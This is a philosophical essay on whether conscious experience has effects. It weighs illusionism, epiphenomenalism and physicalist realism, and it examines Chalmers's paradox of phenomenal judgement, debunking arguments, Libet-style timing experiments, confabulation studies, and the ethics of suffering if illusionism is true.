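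A person with blurred sight and a person with blindsight may make the same judgements about an object but differ in their other judgements. The first says "I can see a blur", while the second denies seeing anything. The blur may also catch the first person's attention, worry them and stay in their memory. Illusionists use these differences to explain why only the first seems to have an experience.

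A critic could remove the differences by imagining someone with blindsight who spontaneously says "I can see a blur", believes it, and reacts exactly as the other person does. It is much less obvious that this person lacks visual experience. Claiming that they do would assume that experience can vary while every judgement and reaction stays the same, as in the zombie argument. The original case shows that seeing involves more than having information about an object, but illusionists already agree with that.

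### Whether insistence explains vividness

Frankish says illusionists must explain how real and vivid phenomenal consciousness seems. Maung thinks they never could, because their theories describe only what an outside observer could describe. Maung argues that if someone judged that they were conscious when they weren't, it would be like nothing for that person, and Maung knows that having a mind isn't like that. This is a more general version of Chalmers's argument from pain, and illusionists will again say that they expect people to be convinced that having a mind is like something.

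Frankish has suggested that the brain might form something like a perceptual representation of its own sensory states, and that people base their judgements on it. Maung replies that if this representation has felt qualities, illusionists have brought consciousness back in, and if it doesn't, it can't explain why experience is vivid. Balog similarly thinks it is pointless to deny that experiences have felt qualities and then attribute those qualities to representations of the experiences.

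Illusionists can accept that the representation has no felt side. A representation need not have the qualities it represents. For example, a novelist can describe a blinding light in black ink. Maung might answer that the description is vivid only to a reader with an imagination, but on the illusionist view, nobody inside the brain reads the representation. The representation makes a pain seem vivid by holding the person's attention, frightening them, leaving a lasting memory and leading them to say that nothing could be more real.

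Suppose neuroscientists could explain all these effects in someone with a burn, down to their insistence that the pain is vivid and that illusionism is absurd. Illusionists think nothing would then be left to explain. In a passage quoted by Scientific American, Dennett wrote that people's conviction that they are not zombies has no support except its own vehemence. Maung thinks the vividness would still need explaining, and that the insistence is only a result or sign of it. The person with the burn can't settle the matter by describing the pain more fully, because the illusionist's explanation would cover the fuller description too.

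Jackson's rule of thumb is that people should not hold opinions that go beyond what best explains how they formed them. The rule favours illusionists, at least against Maung, who grants for the sake of argument that experience plays no causal part in people's judgements about it. By Jackson's rule, the person with the burn then has no good reason to believe in the vividness. Maung answers that people are acquainted with their experiences, and that this acquaintance can justify their judgements without causing them.

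Physicalist realists don't need acquaintance for this purpose. They can say that the vivid pain is the brain state that makes the person insist, so a full explanation of the insistence would have to describe the pain. They would agree with illusionists about every cause of what the person says, but disagree about whether "vivid" accurately describes one of them.

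## How an experience with no effects could be known or reported

A physicalist realist can say that the vividness of the pain from a burn helps cause someone to say "nothing could be more real than this", but an epiphenomenalist can't. On the passive-observer view, the pain may be just as vivid, but the brain would have produced the same words without it, and philosophers would still have written the same books about how vivid pain is.

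### The zombie who writes the same book

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers called this problem the paradox of phenomenal judgement. A phenomenal judgement is a judgement about one's own experience, such as "I'm having a red sensation" or "sensations are mysterious". He treats these judgements as functional states, roughly tendencies to say certain things, draw certain conclusions and act accordingly. A judgement in this sense is a belief minus any feel that goes with it.

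Chalmers imagines a zombie twin of himself who writes at length about the mysteries of consciousness. The twin says he loves deep greens and purples. He argues with zombie materialists, who are right about his world, and laments the fate of his own zombie twin, who worries about consciousness without having any. Physical processes explain everything the twin writes, because his world contains nothing else. The same processes occur in Chalmers's brain, so they explain what he writes too.

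The paradox comes from four claims.

1. The physical world is causally closed.
2. The physical facts settle what people judge about their experience.
3. The physical facts do not settle what experience people have, or whether they have any.
4. People know that they have experiences.

The first two claims imply that physical causes fully explain phenomenal judgements. The third implies that experience isn't even an implicit part of that explanation. Temperature, by contrast, remains relevant when a physicist explains an event by the motion of molecules, because a full description of the molecules settles the temperature. If a full description of the neurons doesn't settle what anyone feels, it is hard to see how people could know that they feel anything. Interactionists avoid this problem by denying the first claim, and illusionists by denying the fourth. Chalmers thought that all four were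 probably true and that the challenge was to learn to live with them together.

He finds this tolerable for most behaviour. We can explain why someone reaches for a book by saying that their brain has registered it, and the explanation hardly seems to need their experience of seeing it. It is harder to accept that experience plays no part in explaining why people talk about experience.

Chalmers also argued that we should expect talk about consciousness anyway. Suppose engineers build a machine that perceives things and can reflect on what it perceives. If someone asks how it knows there is a red tricycle nearby, an efficiently designed machine won't list its active sensors, because it has no use for that information. It will probably say "I just see it", and that the tricycle just looks red. Before long it might wonder why red looks the way it does. Chalmers concluded that claims about consciousness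 are unsurprising, even though consciousness itself is surprising.

This helps his opponents, because if a well-designed machine would talk about experience whether or not it had any, people's talk about experience is weak evidence that they have it.

### Explaining and explaining away

Frankish uses this point to argue for illusionism. If causes unconnected with a thing fully explain why people believe in it, we have a reason to discount the belief. For example, if we can explain every UFO report without alien craft, we don't need to suppose that the craft exist. Chalmers called this the most powerful argument for anyone who wants to reduce or eliminate consciousness. He set it out formally in *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* and returned to the subject in *Debunking arguments for illusionism about consciousness* (2020), where he replied to commentators on that paper.

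1. Our beliefs about consciousness have a correct explanation that is independent of consciousness.
2. If there is such an explanation, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

The conclusion is weaker than illusionism, since an unjustified belief may still be true. But anyone who accepts the conclusion has little reason left to believe in felt qualities.

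Much depends on what "independent" means. Suppose you believe that the word "exit" is on a screen. An engineer could explain your belief by describing pixels, light and your visual system, without using the concept of a word. You would still be right, because the lit pixels make up the word, so the engineer has explained the word without explaining it away. A sceptic about UFOs does explain them away, because nothing in the sceptic's account is an alien craft described in other terms.

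Chalmers uses tables to make the same point. Physicists could explain our beliefs about tables without mentioning tables, and the brain processes behind a belief in a table could occur in someone who was hallucinating one. Neither fact is a reason to doubt that tables exist, since tables do cause our beliefs about them. We would have reason to doubt it if we discovered that neither tables nor anything they consist of caused those beliefs.

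| What people believe in | Can we explain the belief without mentioning it? | Could the same explanation hold without it? | Does it help cause the belief, or consist of things that do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A table in the room | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alien craft, if sceptics are right | Yes | Yes | No |
| Felt qualities, for an epiphenomenalist | Yes | Yes | No |
| Felt qualities, if they are brain states | Yes | No | Yes |

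The debunking argument is strong against the epiphenomenalist's felt qualities, because they have the same entries as the alien craft. It is much weaker against felt qualities that are brain states.

In 1996 Chalmers would have resisted this. He thought the paradox arose almost as strongly for physicalist realists, because we can still conceive of zombies, and a zombie's words would have the same explanation as ours. But we can't debunk belief in a thing just by imagining its absence, as his later example of tables shows.

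Pautz (2020), in *Consciousness and Coincidence*, supports the physicalist here with another case. Suppose pain is a state of carbon-based nerve cells, and silicon creatures run the same computations and also say "that hurts". On this theory they aren't in pain, only in a silicon counterpart of it. Pautz still thinks it is no miracle that humans are right when they say they are in pain, because their words come from a carbon-based state and "pain" is their name for that state.

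Physicalist realists still have to answer illusionists who accept that a brain state causes the judgement but ask why anyone should call that state felt. This is the dispute over what the modest concept of qualia contains, and the debunking argument adds little to it.

### True by luck

Maung's point that explaining a belief doesn't show it to be false applies here too. Someone desperately thirsty in a desert may come to believe through wishful thinking that there is water ahead, and the belief may happen to be true.

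A debunker can agree, because the argument is about justification. A walker who learns that thirst alone produced the belief should stop relying on it until they have looked. Maung accepts this and treats the paradox as a serious problem about what justifies people's beliefs.

Chalmers thinks a person with a burn hardly needs to check whether the pain exists. As he argued about vitalism, pain is itself one of the things that need explaining, whereas people proposed UFOs to explain strange events in the sky. He admits that the opposite view is attractive, but says it satisfies us for only about half a minute, until we smell a rose and wonder why the experience is like this.

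In *Not Disillusioned* Frankish says that Chalmers's answer assumes what is in dispute, which is whether conscious experience involves felt qualities or only the illusion of them. Chalmers's zombie twin also wrote the sentence about the rose, with equal conviction. For the answer to work, Chalmers must have something that the twin lacks, and it must bear on what he believes.

### Having the pain as evidence for it

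Chalmers thinks he does have something the twin lacks, the experience itself. On his view, simply having a red experience justifies my belief that I am having one.

The claim that we can know about experiences that have no effects goes against a common account of knowledge. If my belief that John is in the pool has no causal connection with John or the pool, then I don't know that he is there. Sydney Shoemaker argued in 1975 that we can likewise know about our experiences only if they cause our beliefs about them. An epiphenomenalist could reply that the link needs to be reliable, not causal. The laws of nature pair certain brain states with pain, so people who judge that they are in pain usually are, whereas a zombie never is. Chalmers rejects this reply because it would leave people no more certain of their pains than of their chairs. A person can imagine everything seeming the same without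 the chair but, he thinks, not without the experience.

Chalmers argues that we know our experiences by acquaintance. On his view, having an experience already means standing in a direct relation to it, one more basic than belief, and this relation supplies evidence for beliefs about the experience. People can still be wrong about what they feel, for example when they are distracted. Chalmers's zombie twin says all the same things he does but has no experiences, and so lacks this evidence. To the objection that he would have held the belief even without the experience, Chalmers answers "So what?", because he does have the experience and therefore the evidence.

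The reply is consistent, but it has an odd consequence. Suppose a juror hears overwhelming evidence of guilt, tosses a coin to decide how to vote, and sincerely believes the result when it comes up "guilty". The juror has excellent reasons for the belief but doesn't hold it because of them, so most of us would say the juror doesn't know that the defendant is guilty. If epiphenomenalism is true, people's pains have no more influence on their judgements than the testimony had on the coin. Chalmers can say acquaintance is unique and its evidence doesn't need to influence anything. But then the main support for acquaintance is the certainty it was supposed to explain, and an illusionist expects people to feel that certainty anyway.

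Pautz, who rejects illusionism, is also unsure that acquaintance delivers certainty. Imagine beings who are acquainted with the redness of tomatoes in the way people supposedly are with their own experiences. If someone gave them strong but misleading arguments that colours are an illusion, they ought to become less confident that there was a red thing in front of them. So acquaintance alone doesn't put a belief beyond doubt. Pautz suggests that we may be certain of being conscious without any explanation of why we are entitled to that certainty.

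Epiphenomenalists also need acquaintance to account for memory. Chalmers recalls the smell of mothballs in a closet from his childhood. If that experience had no effects, it cannot have caused his memory. He suggests that the experience justified a belief at the time, and that this belief caused his present one. He thinks nothing important would be lost if people who insist that memory requires a causal link called this pseudo-memory. But the twin has the same chain of beliefs, so the only difference between remembering a smell and being deluded about one is a moment of acquaintance decades ago that had no effects.

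Talking about experience raises the same problem, since it is unclear how the word "pain" can refer to something that has never affected a speaker. Chalmers answers that "the largest star in the universe" refers to a particular star, whether or not anyone has had any contact with it. But that phrase refers to the star by describing it, and he doesn't think anyone can spell out the concept of consciousness in a description. He therefore has to appeal to acquaintance again.

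### The pain as part of the judgement

The comparison with a coin-tossing juror would fail if an experience were part of the judgement about it. Maung takes up a proposal of this kind from the philosopher Brie Gertler. When a person attends to a pain and judges "this hurts", the judgement contains the pain itself, much as a sentence contains a phrase it quotes. Causes and effects are distinct events, and the pain is part of the judgement, so the relation between them isn't causal. Because the judgement would be incomplete without the pain, Maung concludes that its truth is no coincidence, even if the pain has no effects.

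Chalmers (2003), in *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief*, defends a related view. When Mary first sees red, she can think of her new experience as the kind that red things usually cause in her, or as "this quality", whatever it may be. He argues that she also gains a separate concept of the quality itself, because she learns something when she thinks that the quality she is attending to is *that* one, just as someone can learn that the shape in front of them is a circle. In *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* he uses this view against the debunking argument. If experience partly constitutes beliefs about experience, a physical account of what people say isn't yet an account of what they believe, and their zombie twins don't fully share those beliefs.

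Balog similarly claims that a thought about pain contains the pain, but Balog is a physicalist, so on that view the pain can have effects. An epiphenomenalist has to say that it has none. Yet the judgement "this hurts" presumably makes the person say so. If the pain contributes to that, it has an effect after all. If only the rest of the judgement contributes, the words are produced entirely by something the twin also has. The comparison with quotation doesn't help, because a writer who quotes a phrase has to have read or heard it, so the phrase has affected the writer.

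Chalmers recognises that his first argument leaves something unanswered, and gives a second that doesn't mention belief or justification. He uses "phenomenal intuitions" to mean people's dispositions to judge and report that they are conscious, that consciousness is hard to explain, and so on.

1. Something independent of consciousness explains our phenomenal intuitions.
2. If so, and if the intuitions are correct, it is a coincidence that they are.
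3. It is not a coincidence.
4. So our phenomenal intuitions are not correct.

He accepts that neither acquaintance nor the idea that experience is part of belief helps much here. An epiphenomenalist can answer that laws of nature link brain states to experiences, so the match isn't an accident. But then it seems lucky that we have these laws. In one of Pautz's examples, different laws give everyone the same sensation all the time, a mild warmth like sitting in a lukewarm pool. People would still do everything they do now, including describing sunsets, praising oranges and writing about the astonishing variety of experience.

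This is close to the puzzle about harmony that Cutter and Crummett raise, but Pautz is more exact about who faces it. The puzzle needs three assumptions, namely that experiences are distinct from physical and functional states, that by their nature they give people reasons to believe and want things, and that the physical world is causally closed. Epiphenomenalists who accept all three face the puzzle, and so do physicalists who think that feelings are distinct from brain states but follow from them necessarily. Even if the laws linking feelings to brain states are necessary, that doesn't explain why the two match so neatly. People who identify pains with brain states avoid the puzzle, as long as they also give up the idea that pain by its nature gives a reason to avoid it.

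Pautz, who won't give that up, admits he has no good solution. He doesn't think illusionism solves the puzzle either. If the illusion of pain by its nature gave people a reason to avoid it, the match between that reason and their behaviour would still need an explanation.

### The pain-pleasure inversion chamber

Acquaintance and embedding are both attempts to connect having an experience with knowing about it. Shabasson argues that realists cannot make this connection. He sorts their views by whether consciousness includes an experience, an awareness of the experience or both, and by whether the awareness could be mistaken. He argues that every combination is incoherent.

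Shabasson tests the view that consciousness includes both an experience and an awareness of it, and that the awareness can be mistaken, by imagining a chamber that acts on the brain for ten minutes. On one setting, the occupant has an excruciating experience, but their awareness presents it as highly pleasurable. They leave the chamber remembering pleasure, and say so. On the other setting, the experience is pleasurable but the awareness presents it as excruciating. Shabasson expects that anyone who wanted a nice time would choose the first setting and wouldn't care about the underlying experience. If so, what the ten minutes are like for the occupant depends only on the awareness, not on the experience.

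The case seems to me less clear than Shabasson needs it to be, and the trouble is the word "presents".

If the awareness is itself something felt, then the occupant has a second, pleasant experience, and the realist can say that this is the one that matters. If it is only a judgement, then the occupant in the first setting is in agony but convinced that they are enjoying themselves. Many realists would refuse that setting, or would say that nobody could be in such a state. The occupant's later memories don't settle the matter, because someone who suffered could falsely remember pleasure.

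The chamber is a problem for the passive-observer view because an epiphenomenalist can't easily dismiss it as impossible. If pain has no effect on judgement, only the laws linking brain and experience keep people from spending their whole lives in the first setting. A physicalist realist can say that pain normally causes the judgement, so a mistake on this scale would need a fault in the brain, which neurologists could look for.

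### Experience as a cause after all

According to Chalmers, the physicist Avshalom Elitzur argued in 1989 that because people make claims about consciousness, the laws of physics can't be complete and consciousness must play an active part in directing physical processes. Elitzur also suggested that the second law of thermodynamics might be false. Maung regards this kind of interactionism as a legitimate way out of the paradox, but sets it aside to meet the illusionist's argument in its strongest form.

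Elitzur's argument requires that a purely physical system would not make such claims. Chalmers's tricycle machine is a reason to think it would. Chalmers adds that interactionism does little to remove the paradox anyway. Even if some non-physical influence pushed neurons around, we could describe it entirely by its effects on them, and it would be as hard as before to say why it has to be felt.

Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, offers a more specific version of the idea that consciousness selects among quantum branches. Qualia would steer the brain at each branching point, as a switch sends a train down one track or another. Looking back, we would find a physical cause for everything and conclude that qualia had done nothing, but looking forward from a branching point, we would need qualia to explain why the brain takes the branch on which the person writes about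 the blueness of the ocean.

Brownstein therefore says that zombies are fine-tuned. Without qualia to steer it, a brain would describe experiences only if its smallest parts had started in exactly the right arrangement, which is statistically very unlikely. Brownstein also suggests that conventional computers may never be conscious, because their circuits have no room for such steering.

The argument assumes much of what it sets out to show. If talk about blueness results from the way a brain represents its own activity, as Graziano, Dennett and others propose, ordinary brain mechanisms would need no special luck to produce it. The charge of fine-tuning works only if those mechanisms cannot produce such talk without luck, and nobody has shown that. Dualists also need zombies only to be possible, however unlikely they are. Experimenters could look for evidence of Brownstein's proposal, since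 it requires changes to the Born rule, the standard formula for the probabilities of quantum outcomes. Physicists have found no sign that the rule fails in brains or anywhere else.

Chalmers now thinks the most promising view, for both physicalists and their opponents, is that experience plays the underlying causal role in the processes that produce our judgements about it. Russellian monism is one version of this view. Experience would then help to cause the judgements, which would answer the debunking argument, though he concedes that some appearance of luck would remain.

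### Whether anyone can stop at the passive observer

The debunking argument does not show that epiphenomenalism is contradictory. Someone can still hold the view, as William Robinson does, if they accept that acquaintance justifies beliefs without influencing them and that the laws of nature happen to make what people say about their feelings match those feelings.

Epiphenomenalism undermines the reasoning that leads people to it. The sceptic at the hot stove became an epiphenomenalist by accepting both Closure and Distinctness. The conviction behind Distinctness, that the hurt is something more than brain activity, is a phenomenal judgement. If epiphenomenalism is true, physical causes produced that conviction and would have done so whether or not anything hurt. The hurt, which is the sceptic's evidence for Distinctness, would then have had no influence on their accepting it, unlike their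 evidence for Closure.

Epiphenomenalism therefore seems likely to lead its holders to another view. The conviction behind it has two parts, that the burn hurts and that the hurt is not physical. A sceptic who takes this problem to discredit both parts will probably become an illusionist. A physicalist realist keeps the first part and drops the second. If the hurt is a brain state, it can cause the words "that hurts", and the person who says them has the ordinary kind of reason to believe them. Interactionists can keep both parts if they give up Closure, but they then have to predict gaps in neuroscience that nobody has found. The sceptic gives up least by becoming a physicalist realist, since the existence of the hurt is much more obvious than any theory about what it is made of.

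## What experiments show about experience and the control of behaviour

The sceptic at the hot stove reached the passive-observer view by reasoning about causes, but many psychologists reach a similar view from experiments. They cite studies in which the brain seems to start an action before the person knows about it, and others in which people confidently give the wrong reasons for what they did. Oakley and Halligan rely on both kinds of study.

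### Libet's clock

Before people move of their own accord, a slow electrical change called the readiness potential builds up in the brain, sometimes for a second or more, and electrodes on the scalp can detect it. The physiologist Benjamin Libet wanted to know whether people become aware of wanting to move that early.

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) had students watch a spot of light circle a dial every 2.56 seconds. After at least one full turn, the students flexed their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it. They then reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. The results come from five students, who made the movements in series of 40 because only an average over many movements gave a usable readiness potential.

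In most of the series in which every movement felt spontaneous, the readiness potential began about 535 milliseconds before the forearm muscles became active. On average, the students reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle activity. To check how accurately the students timed events, the researchers gave faint pulses to the hand at unpredictable moments. The students placed these about 50 milliseconds too early, so the wish to move may have come even later than they reported. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a freely chosen act before the person is aware of deciding to act.

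Libet thought awareness could affect behaviour because people still had time to veto a movement, as Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues explain in *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (2023). But in *There Is No Free Won't* (2013), Filevich, Kühn and Haggard let people choose between pressing a key at once and holding back briefly, and found that earlier brain activity predicted the decision to hold back too.

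Readiness potentials also come before movements that people don't consciously intend. Triggiani and colleagues describe an experiment in which eight people counted down in threes while researchers watched for small movements of the wrist or fingers. Readiness potentials came before the movements people failed to notice, though they were smaller. Oakley and Halligan cite similar results for movements that people make under hypnotic suggestion and experience as involuntary.

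### Decision or drift

Suppose a hydrologist lines up the records of every flood on a river by the moment the water topped the bank, and averages the week before each. The average will rise smoothly towards the flood even if the water level varied at random all year, so the rise doesn't show that the flood was already settled a week in advance.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, argued that the readiness potential arises in much the same way. In their model, the instruction to move at some point brings activity in the motor system close to a threshold, and random fluctuations then determine when it crosses. With settings chosen to match how long people waited before moving, the model also closely reproduced the shape of the readiness potential.

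The model predicts that people who hear an unexpected signal to move will respond fastest when their brain activity happens to be near the threshold already. Schurger and colleagues therefore repeated Libet's task with random clicks that told people to press a button immediately. In the half-second before the click, a slow drift like the readiness potential was present for the fastest third of responses but not for the slowest third. Because people couldn't foresee the clicks, the drift could not have been preparation for them.

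On this account, the brain commits to moving only when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement and roughly when people report the urge. The early part of the readiness potential would then not be evidence of an unconscious decision.

The model has not settled the matter. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain signals vary less from trial to trial as a self-initiated action approaches, which suggests some consistent preparation as well as noise. A model in which activity climbs at a steady rate can also explain the shape of the readiness potential.

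In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues tested whether Libet's result applies to choices people care about. They showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some blocks, participants chose which charity should receive $1,000. In others, each charity got $500 whichever key the participant pressed. When the choice affected the donation, participants took 2.3 seconds on average and agreed with their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time. When it didn't, they took 1.0 second and agreed with their ratings 52% of the time.

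The readiness potential appeared before the arbitrary key presses but not before the real choices. The evidence for its absence is only moderate, and five of the 18 people showed a downward trend before real choices, compared with 14 before arbitrary ones. The experiment suggests that a signal found before pointless wrist movements is a poor guide to how people make decisions in general, but it doesn't show that people made the real choices consciously.

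Libet's students had already made one decision when they agreed to move, well before any readiness potential. According to *Why neuroscience does not disprove free will* (2019), intentions that participants form at the start of such an experiment shape the later decision. If so, perhaps only their awareness of the exact moment comes late.

### How firm the times are

*A meta-analysis of Libet-style experiments* (Braun, Wessler and Friese, 2021) combined 43 studies with 804 participants. The table compares its averages with Libet's. His figure for the onset of the readiness potential comes from the main group of spontaneous series.

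| Time relative to the movement | Libet and colleagues | Braun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Brain activity begins | 535 ms before | 698 ms before (6 studies) |
| Person is aware of wanting to move | 204 ms before | 122 ms before (33 studies) |
| Person is aware of moving | 86 ms before | 13 ms after (33 studies) |
| Gap between brain activity and awareness of wanting to move | 343 ms | 479 ms (6 studies) |

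The order of events holds up, but the crucial gap rests on six studies, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 344 to 614 milliseconds. The reported times also seem to depend on which report people make first. Braun and colleagues describe experiments in which people reported when they wanted to move and when they moved, in separate sets of trials. Those who reported the movement first went on to place the wish clearly before it, as Libet's students did. Those who reported the wish first placed the two at about the same time. People may partly work out when they wanted to move, rather than remember it.

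Other researchers interrupt people and ask what they were about to do. Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, asked fluent typists to list as many words as they could in a category, such as animals. At random moments between words, a tone sounded and the typists were asked whether they had been about to type the next word. The point at which they became more likely than not to say yes came more than a second before the researchers' estimate of when they would have started typing. A brain signal like the readiness potential was also stronger before the tone when they said yes.

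Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, got a different result with simple key presses. Participants had to stop if they heard a tone and then say whether they had been preparing to move. The readiness potential was no stronger when they said yes than when they said no. A difference appeared only when the researchers added the trials in which the tone came too late for participants to stop.

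The conflict could come from differences between the tasks, since a typist has a particular word in mind and someone pressing a key has almost nothing to plan. The question may also make people notice a plan they would otherwise have missed. Triggiani and colleagues judge that Libet's clock is inaccurate and that the time of conscious intention is still hard to determine. The newer results don't justify more confidence about that time.

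### Invented reasons

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported that passers-by who compared four identical pairs of stockings preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. No one mentioned position when asked for a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't observe the causes of their choices and instead offer whatever explanation seems plausible.

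In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. People noticed only about a quarter of the switches. When they missed a switch, they often explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by praising a feature that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness.

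Striking cases come from patients whose surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain to treat epilepsy. In the 1970s Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux showed one patient a chicken claw and a snowy scene, sending the image of the claw only to the left half of his brain and the scene only to the right. From a set of pictures, his right hand chose a chicken and his left hand a shovel. The left half of his brain, which controlled his speech, had no information about the snow, and he explained that the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed.

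How often people misjudge their own choices depends on how they examine them. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with switched photographs, but an interviewer first helped some participants to recall in detail how they had made their choice. These participants noticed about 80% of the switches. In the charity experiment, participants' stated preferences predicted nearly all their real choices, which also suggests that people often know what motivates them.

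These studies give illusionism some support, because they show that people can sincerely and fluently give false accounts of their own minds. But the errors concern why people chose something, or which thing they chose. A shopper who overlooks the effect of position may still be right that the stockings felt soft. For illusionism to be true, people must be wrong about whether anything feels like anything, and studies of invented reasons do not test that.

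### What conscious perception adds

Blindsight is the standard example of perception without experience. Patients can often point to a light they deny seeing, or guess which way a line slopes, far more accurately than they would by chance.

The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that these patients do see consciously, but very poorly. Whether people say they saw something depends partly on how much evidence they want before saying yes. Someone whose vision is faint and odd may want a lot of evidence, and so say no. When an experimenter insists on a guess, this caution no longer matters, and the guesses can reveal the remaining vision. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied that caution may explain some of the findings, but that some patients are still much less aware than their accuracy would lead us to expect.

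If Phillips is right, blindsight isn't an example of vision without experience. Even if he is wrong, it doesn't show that experience is useless to people who have it, because blindsight is much worse than ordinary sight. Patients seldom act on what lies in the blind part of their visual field unless someone prompts them.

Experiments with healthy people also suggest that noticing something changes what they can do with it. In 1994 James Debner and Larry Jacoby flashed a word, then showed its first few letters and asked people to complete them with any word except the one they had just seen. People avoided the word when the flash was long enough for them to notice it, but when the flash was too brief, they used the word more often than they would have without the flash.

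In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire found something similar for learning. They played a tone and then blew a puff of air at the eye. When the tone was still sounding as the puff arrived, people learned to blink in advance whether or not they had realised that the tone predicted the puff. When there was a silent gap of half a second or more between the two, only people who had realised this learned to blink in advance.

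In both experiments, the people who were aware of something did better. But they also differed in other ways. A longer flash sends a stronger signal through the visual system, and someone who has realised that tones predict puffs has stored a fact that others have not. (Everyone in the second experiment could hear the tone, so the awareness in question was knowledge of a pattern rather than a felt quality.)

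### Late intentions, mistaken reasons and inert feelings

The experiments give good support to the claim that people often misreport their reasons, and uncertain support to the claim that people become aware of an intention only after the brain has begun to act on it. They don't test the claim that the felt quality of experience has no effects. People who cite this research for the passive-observer view tend to conflate these three claims.

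Epiphenomenalism gets no support from Libet's experiment or from Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study, because it could have accepted the opposite results. If Libet's students had become aware of wanting to move a full second before any readiness potential, an epiphenomenalist could have said that some earlier brain activity produced both the awareness and the movement, and that the feeling of wanting still did nothing. If Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers had all correctly said that the position of the stockings influenced their choice, an epiphenomenalist could have said that the brain is good at keeping track of what causes behaviour.

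An experience that comes too late to start a movement may still change the next one. The pain of a burn, for example, might keep a hand off the stove tomorrow even if it is felt only after the hand has pulled away. Libet's method also relies on some link between awareness and behaviour, because the students had to report when the wish to move appeared. If awareness has no influence on these reports, they are evidence about it only because some brain process produces both.

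To test whether feelings have effects, an experimenter would have to change a feeling without changing the brain, which nobody can do. Brain damage, a masked word and hypnosis all change how the brain processes information, so any difference in behaviour could come from that change alone. The same problem affects evidence that experience does influence behaviour. When conscious perception helps people avoid a word, an epiphenomenalist attributes this to the brain activity that accompanies the experience, while a physicalist realist says that this activity is the experience.

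If Closure is true, even testing a real zombie alongside its conscious twin would not show whether experience controls behaviour, because the two would give identical results. For the same reason, Halligan and Oakley cannot show by experiment that awareness controls nothing and have to assume it.

### Views that predict the same behaviour

The passive-observer view and illusionism also predict the same behaviour. Suppose neuroscientists could record every nerve impulse between someone touching a hot stove and saying "that hurts". The epiphenomenalist would say that a feeling accompanied some of the impulses, and the illusionist would say that some impulses misrepresented others as a feeling, but they would agree about which impulses occurred.

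Experiments can still identify which brain processes make people say that they have felt qualities. If Graziano is right, for example, disrupting the brain's model of its own attention should change what people say about their awareness. Illusionists would welcome this finding about the causes of people's reports, and epiphenomenalists could accept it too.

Interactionists expect some nerve cells to fire without a sufficient physical cause, and to do so regularly when the person feels something. To show this, they would need to find a pattern of firing that neither known causes nor the expected amount of chance could explain. One surprising impulse would not be enough, because nerve cells are noisy and physicists already allow that some events happen by chance.

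The random fluctuations in Schurger and colleagues' model are not evidence of this kind. "Noise" in the model means activity that doesn't reflect any reason for moving at one moment rather than another, and such activity can have ordinary physical causes that nobody has traced. To show that the mind influences this activity, an interactionist would have to measure those causes and show that they didn't fully explain it. Even then, physicists might conclude that they had found a new physical force. To persuade them otherwise, the interactionist would have to show that the extra influence depended on what the person felt, and not just on the state of the brain at the time.

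## Whether suffering still matters if there are no felt qualities

Epiphenomenalists and illusionists expect the same nerve impulses in someone with a burn, but they seem to disagree about whether anything bad is happening to that person. Epiphenomenalists think the person is suffering. Illusionists deny that the burn has a felt quality, and many critics conclude that on their view it does no harm beyond the damage to the skin. In *The Ethical Implications of Illusionism*, Frankish (2024) quotes Galen Strawson's version of this objection, that if illusionism is true, there is no suffering, despite depression, famine and torture, and nobody has ever caused anyone pain.

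The argument has three steps.

1. Suffering is bad because of how it feels.
2. If illusionism is true, suffering does not feel like anything in the relevant sense.
3. So if illusionism is true, suffering is not bad.

Step 3 follows only if suffering is bad solely because of its felt quality. Kammerer's *The normative challenge for illusionist views of consciousness* therefore distinguishes two claims. The weaker is that some felt qualities, such as the hurt of a pain, would be good or bad in themselves. The stronger adds that nothing else is. An illusionist who accepts the stronger claim has to conclude that nothing is good or bad. One who accepts only the weaker can say that pain is bad for other reasons, but will probably have to admit that it is less bad than people think. One who rejects both can try to maintain that pain is as bad as ever, but then has to explain away a conviction that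 nearly everyone shares. Kammerer, himself an illusionist, thinks each option has a drawback.

Even if the argument succeeds, it shows that illusionism is grim, not that it is false. Someone could add the premise that suffering is obviously bad and conclude that illusionism is false. But this is close to Chalmers's argument from pain, and illusionists will answer it in the same way.

### Zombie-Mary at the roadside

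Balog thinks that believing illusionism does moral damage. She imagines Zombie-Mary, who knows a great deal about human biology but has no experiences. When Zombie-Mary sees a road accident, she feels no horror, sadness or even morbid curiosity. Balog infers that she understands neither pain nor why it is bad, because people understand suffering and flourishing through their own experience. If illusionists are right, Balog argues, everyone is like Zombie-Mary, and people who came to believe this would tend to see one another as unfeeling machines and stop caring.

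The description of Zombie-Mary is misleading, though. Balog makes her a physical duplicate of Jackson's Mary, so she must react to the accident exactly as Mary would. She turns pale, runs to the car, holds the driver's hand and sleeps badly for a week. Readers can easily picture a cold observer instead, who would indeed understand little about morality.

Balog also cites a study in which the more capable of experience people thought a creature was, the more they wanted to avoid harming it. But illusionists don't deny that dogs and people are capable of hunger and fear, so the study doesn't show how accepting illusionism would affect anyone. Balog expects illusionists to reply that value depends only on desires and goals, which they can describe without mentioning feelings. She rejects this because she thinks it changes what "value" means.

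### Frankish on what makes pain bad

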